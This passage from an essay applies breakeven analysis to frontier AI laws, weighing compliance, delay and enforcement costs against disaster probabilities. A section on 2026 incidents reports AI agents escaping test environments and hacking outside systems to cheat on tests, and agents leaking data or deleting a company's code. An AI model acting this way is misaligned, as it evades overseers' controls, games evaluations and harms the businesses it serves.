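The cap can therefore improve or worsen the result, depending on which rules the agency repeals, and readers cannot tell from OMB's accounts which has happened. Defenders of the cap could reasonably reply that many old rules have outlived their purpose. An agency could support that claim by estimating F for each repeal, or by publishing a threshold for F, the largest lost benefit at which the repeal would still be worthwhile. The case for the cap would be stronger if agencies routinely did this.

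A low breakeven threshold can still help an agency that has more good proposals than its allowance can cover, because the agency can cite it when asking OMB's director for an exception.

The order's cap does not apply to regulations that concern a military, national security or homeland security function, and the director can exempt other categories. A frontier AI rule aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons might qualify for an exemption, while one aimed at fraud or accidents probably would not. Whether a rule counted against the cap could then depend more on how officials classified the danger than on how much risk the rule removed.

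## What cost estimates for frontier AI laws count

The cost of a law is the numerator of every breakeven threshold, so doubling the cost doubles the risk reduction the law has to achieve. For the chemical plant guards, the cost was simple to calculate because 100 plants each paid $200,000 a year. The cost of frontier AI laws is almost as disputed as the loss. Published estimates range from 5,000 hours of staff time a year for a whole industry to the departure of much of California's AI sector, mainly because they include different things.

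Developers spend money on reports, tests and audits. If a law delays a product or discourages someone from building it, the people who would have used it lose too. Governments pay for enforcement. Fines and fees also come up in the debate, although they are mostly transfers. An analyst has to estimate each of these separately and against the baseline.

### Paperwork

Analysts estimate the cost of paperwork by multiplying the hours each firm needs by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. The US Commerce Department did part of this calculation in September 2024, when it proposed that AI developers report every quarter to its Bureau of Industry and Security (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal applied to anyone planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a set size. These companies would report their plans for the next six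 months, then have 30 days to answer questions about their security, who held the trained models and how the models had performed in safety tests.

The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across all companies, and thought that between zero and 15 companies were large enough to qualify. It gave no dollar figure, but at $100 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $500,000 a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) reports that trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the bureau it had greatly underestimated the work. It also cites a guess of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from the head of a company that helps shops accept crypto payments. If 15 developers each paid that much, the total would be about $9 million to $12 million a year. That is roughly 20 times the $500,000 estimate, but still small for companies that spend hundreds of millions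 of dollars or more on developing a model.

The bureau had already surveyed AI developers in January 2024, and under its proposal, companies that had answered fully would have to report only changes. The hours they spent on that survey belong in the baseline. The proposal would also have required companies to report the results of safety tests but not to run the tests, so its cost estimate should exclude testing. The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

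State laws now overlap in the same way. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. New York amended its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, to bring it closer to California's, which may make it easier to comply with both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that already complies with SB 53 therefore has less to do for New York, but it must still meet a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An analyst who added up separate estimates for the two laws would count the shared paperwork twice.

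### The California assessment

The most detailed paperwork estimate in this debate concerns rules for ordinary businesses. California was writing regulations under its Consumer Privacy Act that would require businesses to assess the risks of some uses of personal data and let people opt out of automated decisions about things like housing and jobs. The state commissioned economists at Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and California State University to analyze the regulations. Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets, describes their method.

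The economists started with the 52,326 businesses that the privacy law covers. They did not know how many of these would also have to assess risks or change their automated systems, so they used scenarios of 25, 50 and 100 percent. After talking to people in the industry, they estimated that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours. They multiplied this by $56.40, a blended hourly wage for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, to get $6,768 per business. The totals for the three scenarios were $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, and the economists used the average, $207 million. They assumed that each later year would cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first. To estimate the cost of changing automated systems, they relied mostly on their own judgment of how long programmers would need.

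| Requirement | Hours per business in the first year | Cost per business | First-year total | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | $6,768 | $207 million | $31 million to $62 million |
| Automated decisions | 240 to 360 | $21,874 to $32,810 | $835 million | $125 million to $250 million |

Two other parts of the package cost more than the risk assessments. Cybersecurity audits came to $2.0 billion in the first year, and general updates to comply with the privacy regulations came to $369 million.

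Rinehart reasonably objects to averaging the three scenarios, because nobody had forecast that 58 percent of businesses would need to comply. He prefers to assume that all of them would, but that is an upper bound, because the risk assessment rule applies only to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk to privacy. His point that small firms may have to hire outsiders is stronger. At $148 an hour, a rate he takes from a website that collects contract prices, a risk assessment costs $17,760.

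He then adds up ten years of costs at a 2 percent discount rate and gets $4 billion to $7 billion for the risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for the rule on automated decisions. Both totals are ten times too high. For the risk assessments, spending $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine comes to about $450 million to $700 million after discounting. The same calculation for automated decisions gives about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. He seems to make the same error in his other ten-year figures. His preferred estimate, which assumes every business complies, should be about $4 billion to $6 billion for the two rules together instead of $39 billion to $61 billion.

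### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart suspects that officials underestimate the hours as well. He cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office examined 200 official estimates of paperwork and found large mistakes, including one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. So he told three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to each rule, and asked them how many hours the work would take.

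| Rule | Official hours in the first year | Language models' hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | ChatGPT 90 to 250; Claude and Grok 400 to 580 |
| California automated decisions | 240 to 360 | ChatGPT 80 to 300; Claude 450 to 640; Grok 480 to 730 |
| Commerce reporting | 333 | ChatGPT 280; Grok 380; Claude 1,140 |

Rinehart got the official figure of 333 hours per company for the Commerce rule by dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies. If only five companies had to report, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

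He concludes that officials may systematically underestimate the burden. The evidence is strongest for later years, where all three models' estimates of the work were higher than California's. It is weaker for the first year, where ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one and two of the three estimates for the Commerce rule are within about 16 percent of the official figure.

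Rinehart's method was inspired by research in which language models simulated 1,052 real people, using interviews with each of them, and the researchers measured how well the simulations matched the people they were based on. But his prompts used no interviews with compliance officers, and he did not compare the results with what any company had spent. The models' answers may reflect little more than how people write about regulation. One way to test the method would be to have the models estimate the cost of an older rule whose real cost is known. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and reasonably offers them as a gut check.

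He later applied the method to a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025). He had several models read the June 2025 version, and they estimated that a developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $148 an hour, the first year would cost each developer $160,000 to $420,000, or at most about $4 million for ten developers.

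*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) used four models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that could cover companies using ordinary spreadsheets. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Over the same period, the RAISE estimate comes to about $0.5 million to $2.5 million at $148 an hour. An ordinary company seems unlikely to pay more to comply with a law on automated decisions than a frontier developer would pay to comply with one on catastrophic risk. The most likely explanation is that the RAISE figure leaves out much of the testing.

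### Ordinary businesses and frontier developers

Rinehart suggests that the California assessment gives a lower bound for what AI regulation might cost elsewhere. This is reasonable for Colorado's AI law and a Connecticut proposal, which contain similar provisions, but not for frontier AI laws.

The California total is large because the rules reach tens of thousands of businesses, whereas *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms at the frontier. If ten developers each paid $6,768 for a risk assessment, the total would be less than $70,000. That figure isn't a useful estimate either, because frontier developers would have to do different work. A retailer assessing its use of customer data has to explain what the data is for and whether the risks outweigh the benefits. A frontier developer may have to find out whether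 its model could help someone make a biological weapon, which takes specialists, computing power and repeated experiments.

Many of the businesses in the California assessment would also start with little or nothing in place, while frontier developers already publish safety policies and test their models. The effects on other people differ too. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules on the uses of AI can burden developers indirectly, because customers who face compliance costs buy less. Rules on developers leave customers free to use the product as they like, but a rule that delays the product makes all of its customers wait.

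The number of firms can also grow, because a law that covers any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will reach more companies as computing gets cheaper. For this reason, SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came to cover only models whose computing power also cost at least $100 million. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If each developer spends $5 million a year on compliance, a law that reaches ten of them costs $50 million a year and one that reaches fifty costs $250 million. An estimate should therefore include the number of companies expected in later years as well as in the first.

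### Tests and audits

SB 1047 would have required more of developers than any of the later state laws. Under the June 2024 version, developers would have had to protect a model from theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training it. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and from 2028 they would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor. A cost estimate for these duties would have to include testers' salaries, computing power and outside specialists' fees, most of which an estimate based on hours of office work leaves out.

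The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Supporters of SB 53 similarly wrote that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025).

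As with the chemical plants that already had guards, existing precautions lower a law's benefit along with its cost. If developers only claim to run safety tests, a law requiring them costs more and achieves more. Suppose ten developers each already spend $20 million a year on safety tests, and the law requires tests that cost $25 million. The law costs each developer $5 million a year, or $50 million in total. Counting the full $25 million per developer would give $250 million.

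The cost also depends on what developers would do later without the law. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said that most companies would not have to change much and that the law would ensure no company had an economic incentive to cut corners. Both statements can be true if developers test carefully today but competition would lead them to test less without the law. In the example, suppose that each developer would eventually cut its testing to $10 million without the law. The law would then cost $15 million per developer, three times as much, but it would also preserve tests that would otherwise disappear. Anyone who expects this decline in testing should use both the higher cost and the higher benefit.

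Audits are easier to price, because the costs are a fee and some staff time, and accountants and security firms already sell comparable services. In the California privacy assessment, cybersecurity audits cost almost twice as much as the risk assessment and automated decision rules combined, which suggests that audits can be a large expense. A frontier developer might pay far more per audit than an average business, but there are few such developers. If an annual audit cost each of ten developers $1 million in fees and $500,000 in staff time, the total would be $15 million a year. Developers that already hire outside evaluators would pay less.

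Legislators often add or remove audit requirements while amending a bill, so a cost estimate can go out of date within weeks. The July 2025 version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, but the September version, which passed, did not.

### Delayed releases

All of these sums are small compared with the possible cost of delay. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the June version would eventually have required them to get an auditor's certificate before release. Suppose the law also delays new products by one month for the ten developers who together spend $50 million a year on compliance. If those products are worth $60 billion a year to users, the delay costs users $5 billion, a hundred times the developers' annual compliance spending. None of the estimates described here includes a figure for the cost of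 delay.

The $5 billion depends on several assumptions that an analyst should state. The most important is that users have no alternative during the delay. In practice, they usually keep the previous version or switch to a competitor. If these alternatives provide 90 percent of the new model's value, the month of delay costs $500 million. The law may also cause less than a month of delay, because developers test their models anyway. If they would have spent three weeks of the month testing without the law, the law adds only one week.

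| Assumption | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|
| Users have no substitute | $5 billion |
| Older products provide 90 percent of the value | $500 million |
| Developers would have waited three weeks anyway | About $1.2 billion |
| Both of the last two | About $115 million |

Even the lowest figure is more than twice the compliance cost. But if developers can write the required reports while finishing the product, the law causes no delay and costs $50 million. The cost therefore depends heavily on how the legislature drafts the duty. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, which should cause a delay only if the report is not ready. A law that makes developers wait for an official's approval could delay a product for months after it is ready.

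The cost of a delay also depends on whether it happens once or every year. A single loss of $5 billion, spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate, has an annualized cost of about $710 million. If the law makes every release a month late, users are always a month behind where they would have been, and the yearly cost depends on how fast the products are improving. If the products' value to users is rising by $12 billion a year, the delay costs about $1 billion a year.

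Analysts can easily count the same loss twice when they estimate the cost of a delay. Suppose users pay $20 billion a year for products that are worth $60 billion to them. The $60 billion already includes the revenue developers would lose in a delay, so the two should not be added. The analyst should instead subtract the cost of resources the delay saves, such as electricity. If running the products costs $10 billion a year, the net loss to society is $50 billion a year, or about $4.2 billion for a month's delay.

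A developer probably knows how long a required test took and whether it delayed a release, but it has a reason to exaggerate. A regulator can check by comparing release dates before and after a law takes effect, or by looking for models released later in one place than in another. Both comparisons are rough, since developers delay products for many reasons.

### Forgone innovation

The broadest claims about cost concern products and companies that a law would prevent from ever existing. In August 2024, the consulting firm Encina Advisors published an analysis of SB 1047, *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*. The firm predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state because companies would be unsure when they were liable. It said the loss was hard to quantify and gave figures for the size of the industry instead.

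Some of these figures are specific to AI. California had 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies on a Forbes list, and AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $27.4 billion in 2023. Other figures cover much more than AI. The analysis counts 111,259 jobs and $24.0 billion in yearly wages in research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, the official category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of these people do not work on AI, and SB 1047 applied only to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The analysis also gives a 32 percent rise in the state's capital gains tax revenue over ten years, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The correct figure is 132 percent, and AI companies account for only part of the increase.

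These numbers are what California could lose if the whole sector left. To estimate the cost of SB 1047, Encina also needed the share that would have left because of the bill, which it did not give. If 1 percent of the jobs had gone, about 1,100 people earning a combined $240 million a year would have been affected. Since most of them would have found work elsewhere, the cost to society would have been the drop in what they produced, plus the expense of moving.

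Cost estimates also depend on whose losses the analyst counts. Encina thought that companies would find it attractive to move to other American states. If they did, California would lose wages and taxes, most of which the other states would gain. A state legislator may reasonably care about that loss, but a national analysis would treat it largely as a transfer. The country would still lose something if companies did worse away from the investors and specialists clustered around San Francisco. An analyst also should not count both compliance and relocation costs for the same firm, because a firm that leaves avoids the compliance cost and presumably moves only if moving is cheaper.

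Uncertainty about what a law covers is a more serious concern than the figures. Encina quoted a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who asked whether data, salaries and earlier training runs would count toward the $100 million. Investors who cannot tell whether a law covers a startup may avoid the startup even if the law turns out not to apply. An analyst could look for this effect by comparing investment in California with investment elsewhere after such a bill passes, although interest rates and news about AI would make the effect hard to isolate.

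California's independent Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) was more cautious than Encina. In January 2026 it reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission that would oversee frontier AI companies. It noted that companies might change their research or investment in response, which would affect tax revenue, but called this uncertain and gave no figure.

### Enforcement and transfers

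The most precise published figures are for state spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million each year after, to pay for outside consultants and eight staff. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee also listed costs of unknown size, including enforcing the bill's whistleblower protections and court time, which it put at about $1,000 an hour.

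This estimate, like most written for state legislators, leaves out what developers would spend. It is also based on an earlier version of the bill, in which developers reported incidents to the attorney general. In the final version, they report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the last analysis before the legislature's final vote repeated the old figures. The Department of Justice has since asked for money to carry out the law, including around $250,000 a year for consultants, according to Industry Insider — California's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*. CalCompute's cost should not count toward that of the safety provisions, since the state could build it without them.

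A dedicated regulator would cost more. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the proposed commission to need tens of millions of dollars a year, funded mostly by fees, assessments and penalties. New York is setting up an office for the RAISE Act within its Department of Financial Services. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, would have created a Board of Frontier Models. The June version would also have charged developers fees to cover the cost of oversight.

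Such fees are transfers. If a regulator spends $20 million a year and charges ten developers $2 million each, the cost to society is $20 million, but an analyst who added the fees to the regulator's budget would report $40 million. Fines are also transfers, and only the lawyers' time on both sides adds to the cost to society. Under the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing power faced a fine of $5 million for a first violation and up to $15 million for a later one. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

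The damages a developer pays to people its model has injured are a transfer, and the injury itself belongs with the harms the law is meant to prevent. But the threat of liability may lead the developer to buy insurance, run extra tests or delay a product. The tests, the delay and the administrative part of the insurance premium are costs. Encina's warning about liability therefore describes a real cost, but the potential damages do not measure it.

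### Estimates for each law

The estimates are hard to compare because each covers a different part of the cost.

| Law or proposal | Author and method | What it counts | Figure | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Encina Advisors, from industry statistics | Jobs, wages and taxes at stake | No estimate of the loss | Not stated |
| California SB 53 | California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, partly from agencies' own estimates | State spending | $1.1 million, then $2 million a year, for enforcement; $2.5 million for CalCompute | The state |
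| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Rinehart, from language models | Hours per developer | 1,070 to 2,810, then 280 to 1,600 a year | AEI published it |
| Commerce Department proposal, 2024 | The Bureau of Industry and Security, method not explained | Hours for the whole industry | 5,000 a year | The federal government |

None of these figures covers Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits. Rinehart's RAISE estimate comes closest, because the bill's June 2025 text included audits by outside firms. But it gives only total hours, so readers can't separate the audit hours from the rest, and it is unclear whether the models' estimates include the auditors' own time.

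The European Commission's cost estimate for the EU AI Act has a similar gap. It covers the original 2021 proposal, so it leaves out the duties that legislators later added for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. Since August 2025 these duties have required developers to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The duties also affect the baseline for American laws, because a company that already does this work to sell in Europe should not count it again as a cost of complying with California's or New York's law.

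Almost everyone who has published a cost estimate has had a stake in the outcome. The California Chamber of Commerce led the business coalition against SB 1047, and its newsletter, CalChamber Alert, publicized Encina's findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) without saying who had commissioned them. According to a notice on Rinehart's 2025 testimony, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, AEI is nonpartisan and takes no institutional positions, but he argues in his articles against most of the bills whose costs he estimates. The supporters who called SB 53's burden minimal included its sponsors. The Commerce Department had a reason to keep its estimate of the paperwork low, while California's Department of Justice was asking for money and had a reason not to keep its own estimate low.

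These interests do not make the figures wrong, and readers can check some of the figures, such as Rinehart's ten-year totals. Claims about developers' spending are harder to check because only the developers have the accounts. SB 53 has applied to developers since January 2026, so California could ask each one what it spent to comply, what it would have spent anyway, and whether compliance delayed any release.

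## Breakeven thresholds for frontier AI rules

The official estimates for frontier AI laws give the cost of a law but not how much risk it would have to remove to repay that cost.

The latest federal measure does not require such a calculation either. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which the government will assess models with advanced hacking abilities before their release. Developers take part voluntarily (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Agencies have to analyze the significant rules they write, but that requirement does not apply here because a request for voluntary cooperation is not a rule.

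### RAND's study of research spending

Researchers at RAND have applied the method to AI, though to public spending instead of regulation. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a page where readers vote on claims about the study, they used breakeven analysis to examine whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. RAND also published a report in October 2025 on the conditions under which measures to prevent, limit and respond to AI disasters would repay their costs.

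It makes sense to use a range of assumptions, since there is no agreement on the size of the loss or the baseline risk. But research spending differs from a rule in ways that change the calculation. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year for ten years on AI safety research, and that a disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the research reduced the risk immediately, but only while the funding lasted, it would have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points to break even.

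Neither condition is realistic. If the results take five years to reach developers, the threshold more than doubles, as it did when the chemical plant guards needed five years of recruiting and training. But developers still know a technique after its funding ends. If the results keep reducing the risk for another ten years, the threshold falls back to between 0.008 and 0.011 points, about where it started.

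Developers also have to use the research for it to reduce risk. If the developers who adopt the new methods account for half of the danger, the methods must cut the risk at those firms by twice as much to break even as they would if every developer adopted them. A rule requiring every developer to adopt them would remove this problem but add compliance costs, so an analyst should then calculate one threshold for the research and the rule together.

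### Two costs and two disasters

The previous section used two invented costs for a frontier AI law, $50 million a year for ten developers' compliance and $5 billion for a one-month delay to their products. Suppose the law costs one of these amounts every year, and that without it the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year. The table shows how far the law has to lower that chance to break even, in percentage points and as a share of the baseline.

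| Yearly cost of the law | Disaster costing $100 billion | Disaster costing $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05 points (5 percent of the baseline) | 0.0005 points (0.05 percent) |
| $5 billion | 5 points (impossible) | 0.05 points (5 percent) |

A $100 billion disaster is about as costly as a very destructive hurricane. At a 1 percent yearly chance, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, so a law aimed only at that disaster is worth at most $1 billion a year. The $5 billion law could break even only if the baseline yearly chance were at least 5 percent.

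The limit also restricts how long the law can delay products and still break even. If each month of delay costs users $5 billion and developers spend $50 million on compliance, a law that delays products by more than about six days a year would cost more than eliminating the whole danger is worth. Whether a law can break even therefore depends much more on the assumptions about delay than on compliance costs. The next table adds the $50 million to each of the delay costs from the previous section and compares the total with the $100 billion disaster.

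| Delay caused by the law | Yearly cost with compliance | Share of disasters the law must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 5 percent |
| One month a year; older products nearly as good, and developers would have waited three weeks anyway | $165 million | 17 percent |
| One month a year; older products nearly as good | $550 million | 55 percent |
| One month, once in ten years; no substitutes | $760 million | 76 percent |
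| One month a year; developers would have waited three weeks anyway | $1.25 billion | Impossible |
| One month a year; no substitutes | $5.05 billion | Impossible |

An opponent of the law can choose the last row and a supporter can choose the first without either making an arithmetic error. They disagree about whether a developer could write its reports while finishing the product, and about how good last year's model is. Evidence could settle both of these questions, though it could not settle what the baseline is.

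The table keeps the baseline at 1 percent a year while the disaster becomes a hundred times worse, so in the $10 trillion column even the $5 billion law would break even by preventing one disaster in twenty. But in most fields where people have kept records, larger disasters are rarer. If each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster ten times less likely, the chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 0.01 percent a year. The expected loss is then $1 billion again, and the $5 billion law would cost five times as much as it could save, even if it eliminated the risk.

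A law might reduce the chance of disasters of every size, so an analyst can add up their expected losses. On the same assumption, disasters of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion have a combined expected loss of $3 billion a year. The $50 million law would have to prevent less than 2 percent of them to break even, and the $5 billion law still could not break even. If instead each tenfold increase in damage makes a disaster only three times less likely, the total is about $15 billion a year, and the $5 billion law has to prevent about a third of disasters. An analyst who uses a very large loss should therefore say how the probability changes with the size of the disaster, because that relationship can matter as much as the loss itself.

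### Thresholds from published figures

Published estimates for AI laws each leave out part of the cost, so thresholds based on them are too low, but they still indicate the scale. Rinehart used language models to estimate that the paperwork for New York's RAISE Act would cost no more than about $4 million in the first year for ten developers. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1 percent baseline probability, the law would have to prevent 1 in 250 such disasters to break even at that cost. The true threshold is higher, because his estimate seems to omit much of the cost of testing.

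Budgets are easier to verify than compliance costs. The US government tests models at a small division of the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Testing by the center would break even against $100 billion disasters if it prevented 1 in 100 of them. With a British-sized budget of roughly $80 million, it would have to prevent 8 in 100. These thresholds count only the center's budget. The threshold for a rule would also include the staff time developers spend on the tests. Enlarging the center to British size would be worthwhile only if the added $70 million prevented another 7 in 100, which would be harder if the first few tests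 are the most useful.

At the other extreme, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported that, by Jones's model of AI risk, spending on reducing the risk should be at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. To break even against the $10 trillion disaster, that spending would have to lower the yearly chance of the disaster by 3.1 percentage points, three times the baseline. Jones, however, has extinction in mind. If everyone in the United States died and each life were valued at $10 million, the loss would be about $3.4 quadrillion, and the spending would have to lower the yearly chance by about 0.009 points. He assumes a total risk of 1 percent, arriving after ten years, which is equivalent to about 0.1 percent a year. The spending would therefore have to remove about 9 percent of the risk to break even, but by his own formula it would remove a little over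 3 percent.

The published case for smaller sums is much stronger. Shulman and Thornley value a global catastrophe at $1.3 quadrillion in American lives and use Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in a century. On those figures, the expected loss is about $1.4 trillion a year, so a $5 billion law would have to prevent about 1 AI catastrophe in 270 to break even, and a $50 million law about 1 in 27,000. Anyone who accepts both inputs will find that nearly every law passes. A reader who doubts this result has to reject Ord's probability, the value placed on the deaths, or the claim that the law helps at all.

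### How likely a disaster is

Experts give probabilities over different periods, so an analyst has to convert them to yearly rates before using them in a threshold. Ord's 10 percent in a century is about 0.1 percent a year if the danger is constant. Jones's 1 percent in ten years is almost the same yearly rate, though the figure is ten times smaller. The hypothetical 1 percent a year is about ten times higher than either of these rates. Over a century it would imply a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster, which is believable for a $100 billion loss but well above these estimates for extinction.

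The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites is harder to use. Its median answers to two questions were 5 and 10 percent, which come to about 0.26 and 0.53 percent a year if respondents meant the next 20 years, or 0.05 and 0.1 percent if they meant the next century. The choice of period therefore changes the yearly figure about fivefold, and the wording of the question changes it about twofold. The median also doesn't show how extreme the highest and lowest answers were, and an official who averaged the answers instead would give more weight to the most alarmed respondents.

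The table shows what this spread does to the thresholds, using the $10 trillion disaster.

| Yearly chance without the law | Share the $50 million law must prevent | Share the $5 billion law must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.05 percent | 5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.05 percent | 1 percent | 100 percent |

The experts' disagreement over the baseline hardly matters for the cheap law, which would break even at every baseline in the table if it prevented a tenth of disasters. It matters much more for the expensive law, which breaks even easily at the top of the table but would have to prevent every disaster to do so at the bottom.

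Extinction would cost more than $10 trillion, so the chance of a disaster costing at least that much cannot be lower than the chance of extinction, and is probably a good deal higher. The survey estimates of extinction risk therefore give a lower bound for the baseline. If the researchers surveyed are right about extinction, a law that passes the breakeven test at a baseline of 0.05 percent would also pass at the true figure. An official who thinks they exaggerated the risk cannot rely on that bound.

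None of these estimates is exactly the right baseline, because most respondents do not say which precautions they expect developers to take or which laws they expect governments to pass. Someone who says 5 percent may already be assuming strict regulation, in which case the baseline without the law is higher and the threshold is easier to meet. A survey could correct this by asking for the probability with and without a named law. The difference would estimate how much the law reduces the risk, which is the number the threshold requires.

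The baseline may also change as more companies join the field. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. The political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assume that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. In their model, as more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them even if they quit.

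If the model is right, an analyst who takes today's safety spending as the baseline will underestimate what a law could preserve. Suppose that new entrants would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The $50 million law would then have to prevent about 3 percent of $100 billion disasters instead of 5 percent, if its cost stayed the same. But the new entrants would also have to comply. With twenty firms, the law would cost $100 million and would have to prevent almost 7 percent of those disasters. The model gives a reason to expect the danger to grow but does not estimate how fast.

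### The incidents of 2026

AI systems caused real harm in 2026, which might seem to make these probabilities easier to estimate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, lists reports from just ten weeks, including some of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, breaking out of their test environments and hacking outside systems to cheat on their tests. He also mentions a "not insignificant chance" that AI could destroy humanity, and argues for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

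The incidents are good evidence about the kind of harm they caused, but much weaker evidence about catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) places the year's damaging incidents at the lower end of the cost scale, citing examples such as agents that leaked sensitive information or deleted a company's code, and chatbots that gave harmful advice. He and his RAND colleague David Frelinger have also drawn up scenarios for worse events, by analogy with cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters. The scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well below the level of a national catastrophe.

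Jackson thinks frequent accidents are likely whatever precautions people take. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex systems with closely linked parts, small failures combine in ways that nobody can foresee. Adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems should make accidents more common. So a year of small incidents would probably occur whether or not the world was heading for catastrophe.

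A year like 2026 should change an official's estimate only slightly. Suppose the official thinks two theories are equally likely, one in which the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 percent and one in which it is 0.05 percent, for an average of 0.525 percent. If a year like 2026 had a 95 percent chance of happening under the first theory and an 80 percent chance under the second, then by Bayes' rule the probability of the first theory rises from 50 to about 54 percent, and the average yearly chance of catastrophe rises to about 0.57 percent.

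An official could reasonably assign other chances, because agents might be much more likely to hack outsiders to improve a test score if developers cannot control their systems. If a year with such incidents had only a 20 percent chance under the reassuring theory, the alarming theory's probability would rise to about 83 percent, and the yearly chance of catastrophe to about 0.83 percent. The evidence could therefore be strong, but anyone who claims so should explain why the incidents were unlikely under the reassuring theory.

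Preventing small harms, such as ordinary cyberattacks, offsets part of a law's cost. If AI incidents cost American firms $500 million a year, a law costing $50 million a year would break even by preventing a tenth of those losses, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

Many of these incidents happen at companies that use AI, but frontier AI laws apply to companies that develop it. Jackson cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already adopting AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework does not stop a customer from giving an agent access to its only copy of a database. Before subtracting the cost of small incidents, an analyst should therefore sort them by whether the developer could have prevented them.

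Jackson recommends resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from incidents, as much as prevention. Resilience lowers the loss from a disaster instead of its probability, so its threshold is a reduction in damage. A $50 million program has to reduce the expected $1 billion yearly loss by the same 5 percent, which means making a $100 billion disaster about $5 billion less damaging. Resilience also works against disasters caused by foreign or unregulated developers, whom an American law cannot reach. Officials can test parts of it in advance, for example by timing how long a hospital takes to restore its records.

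### Evidence that a law would work

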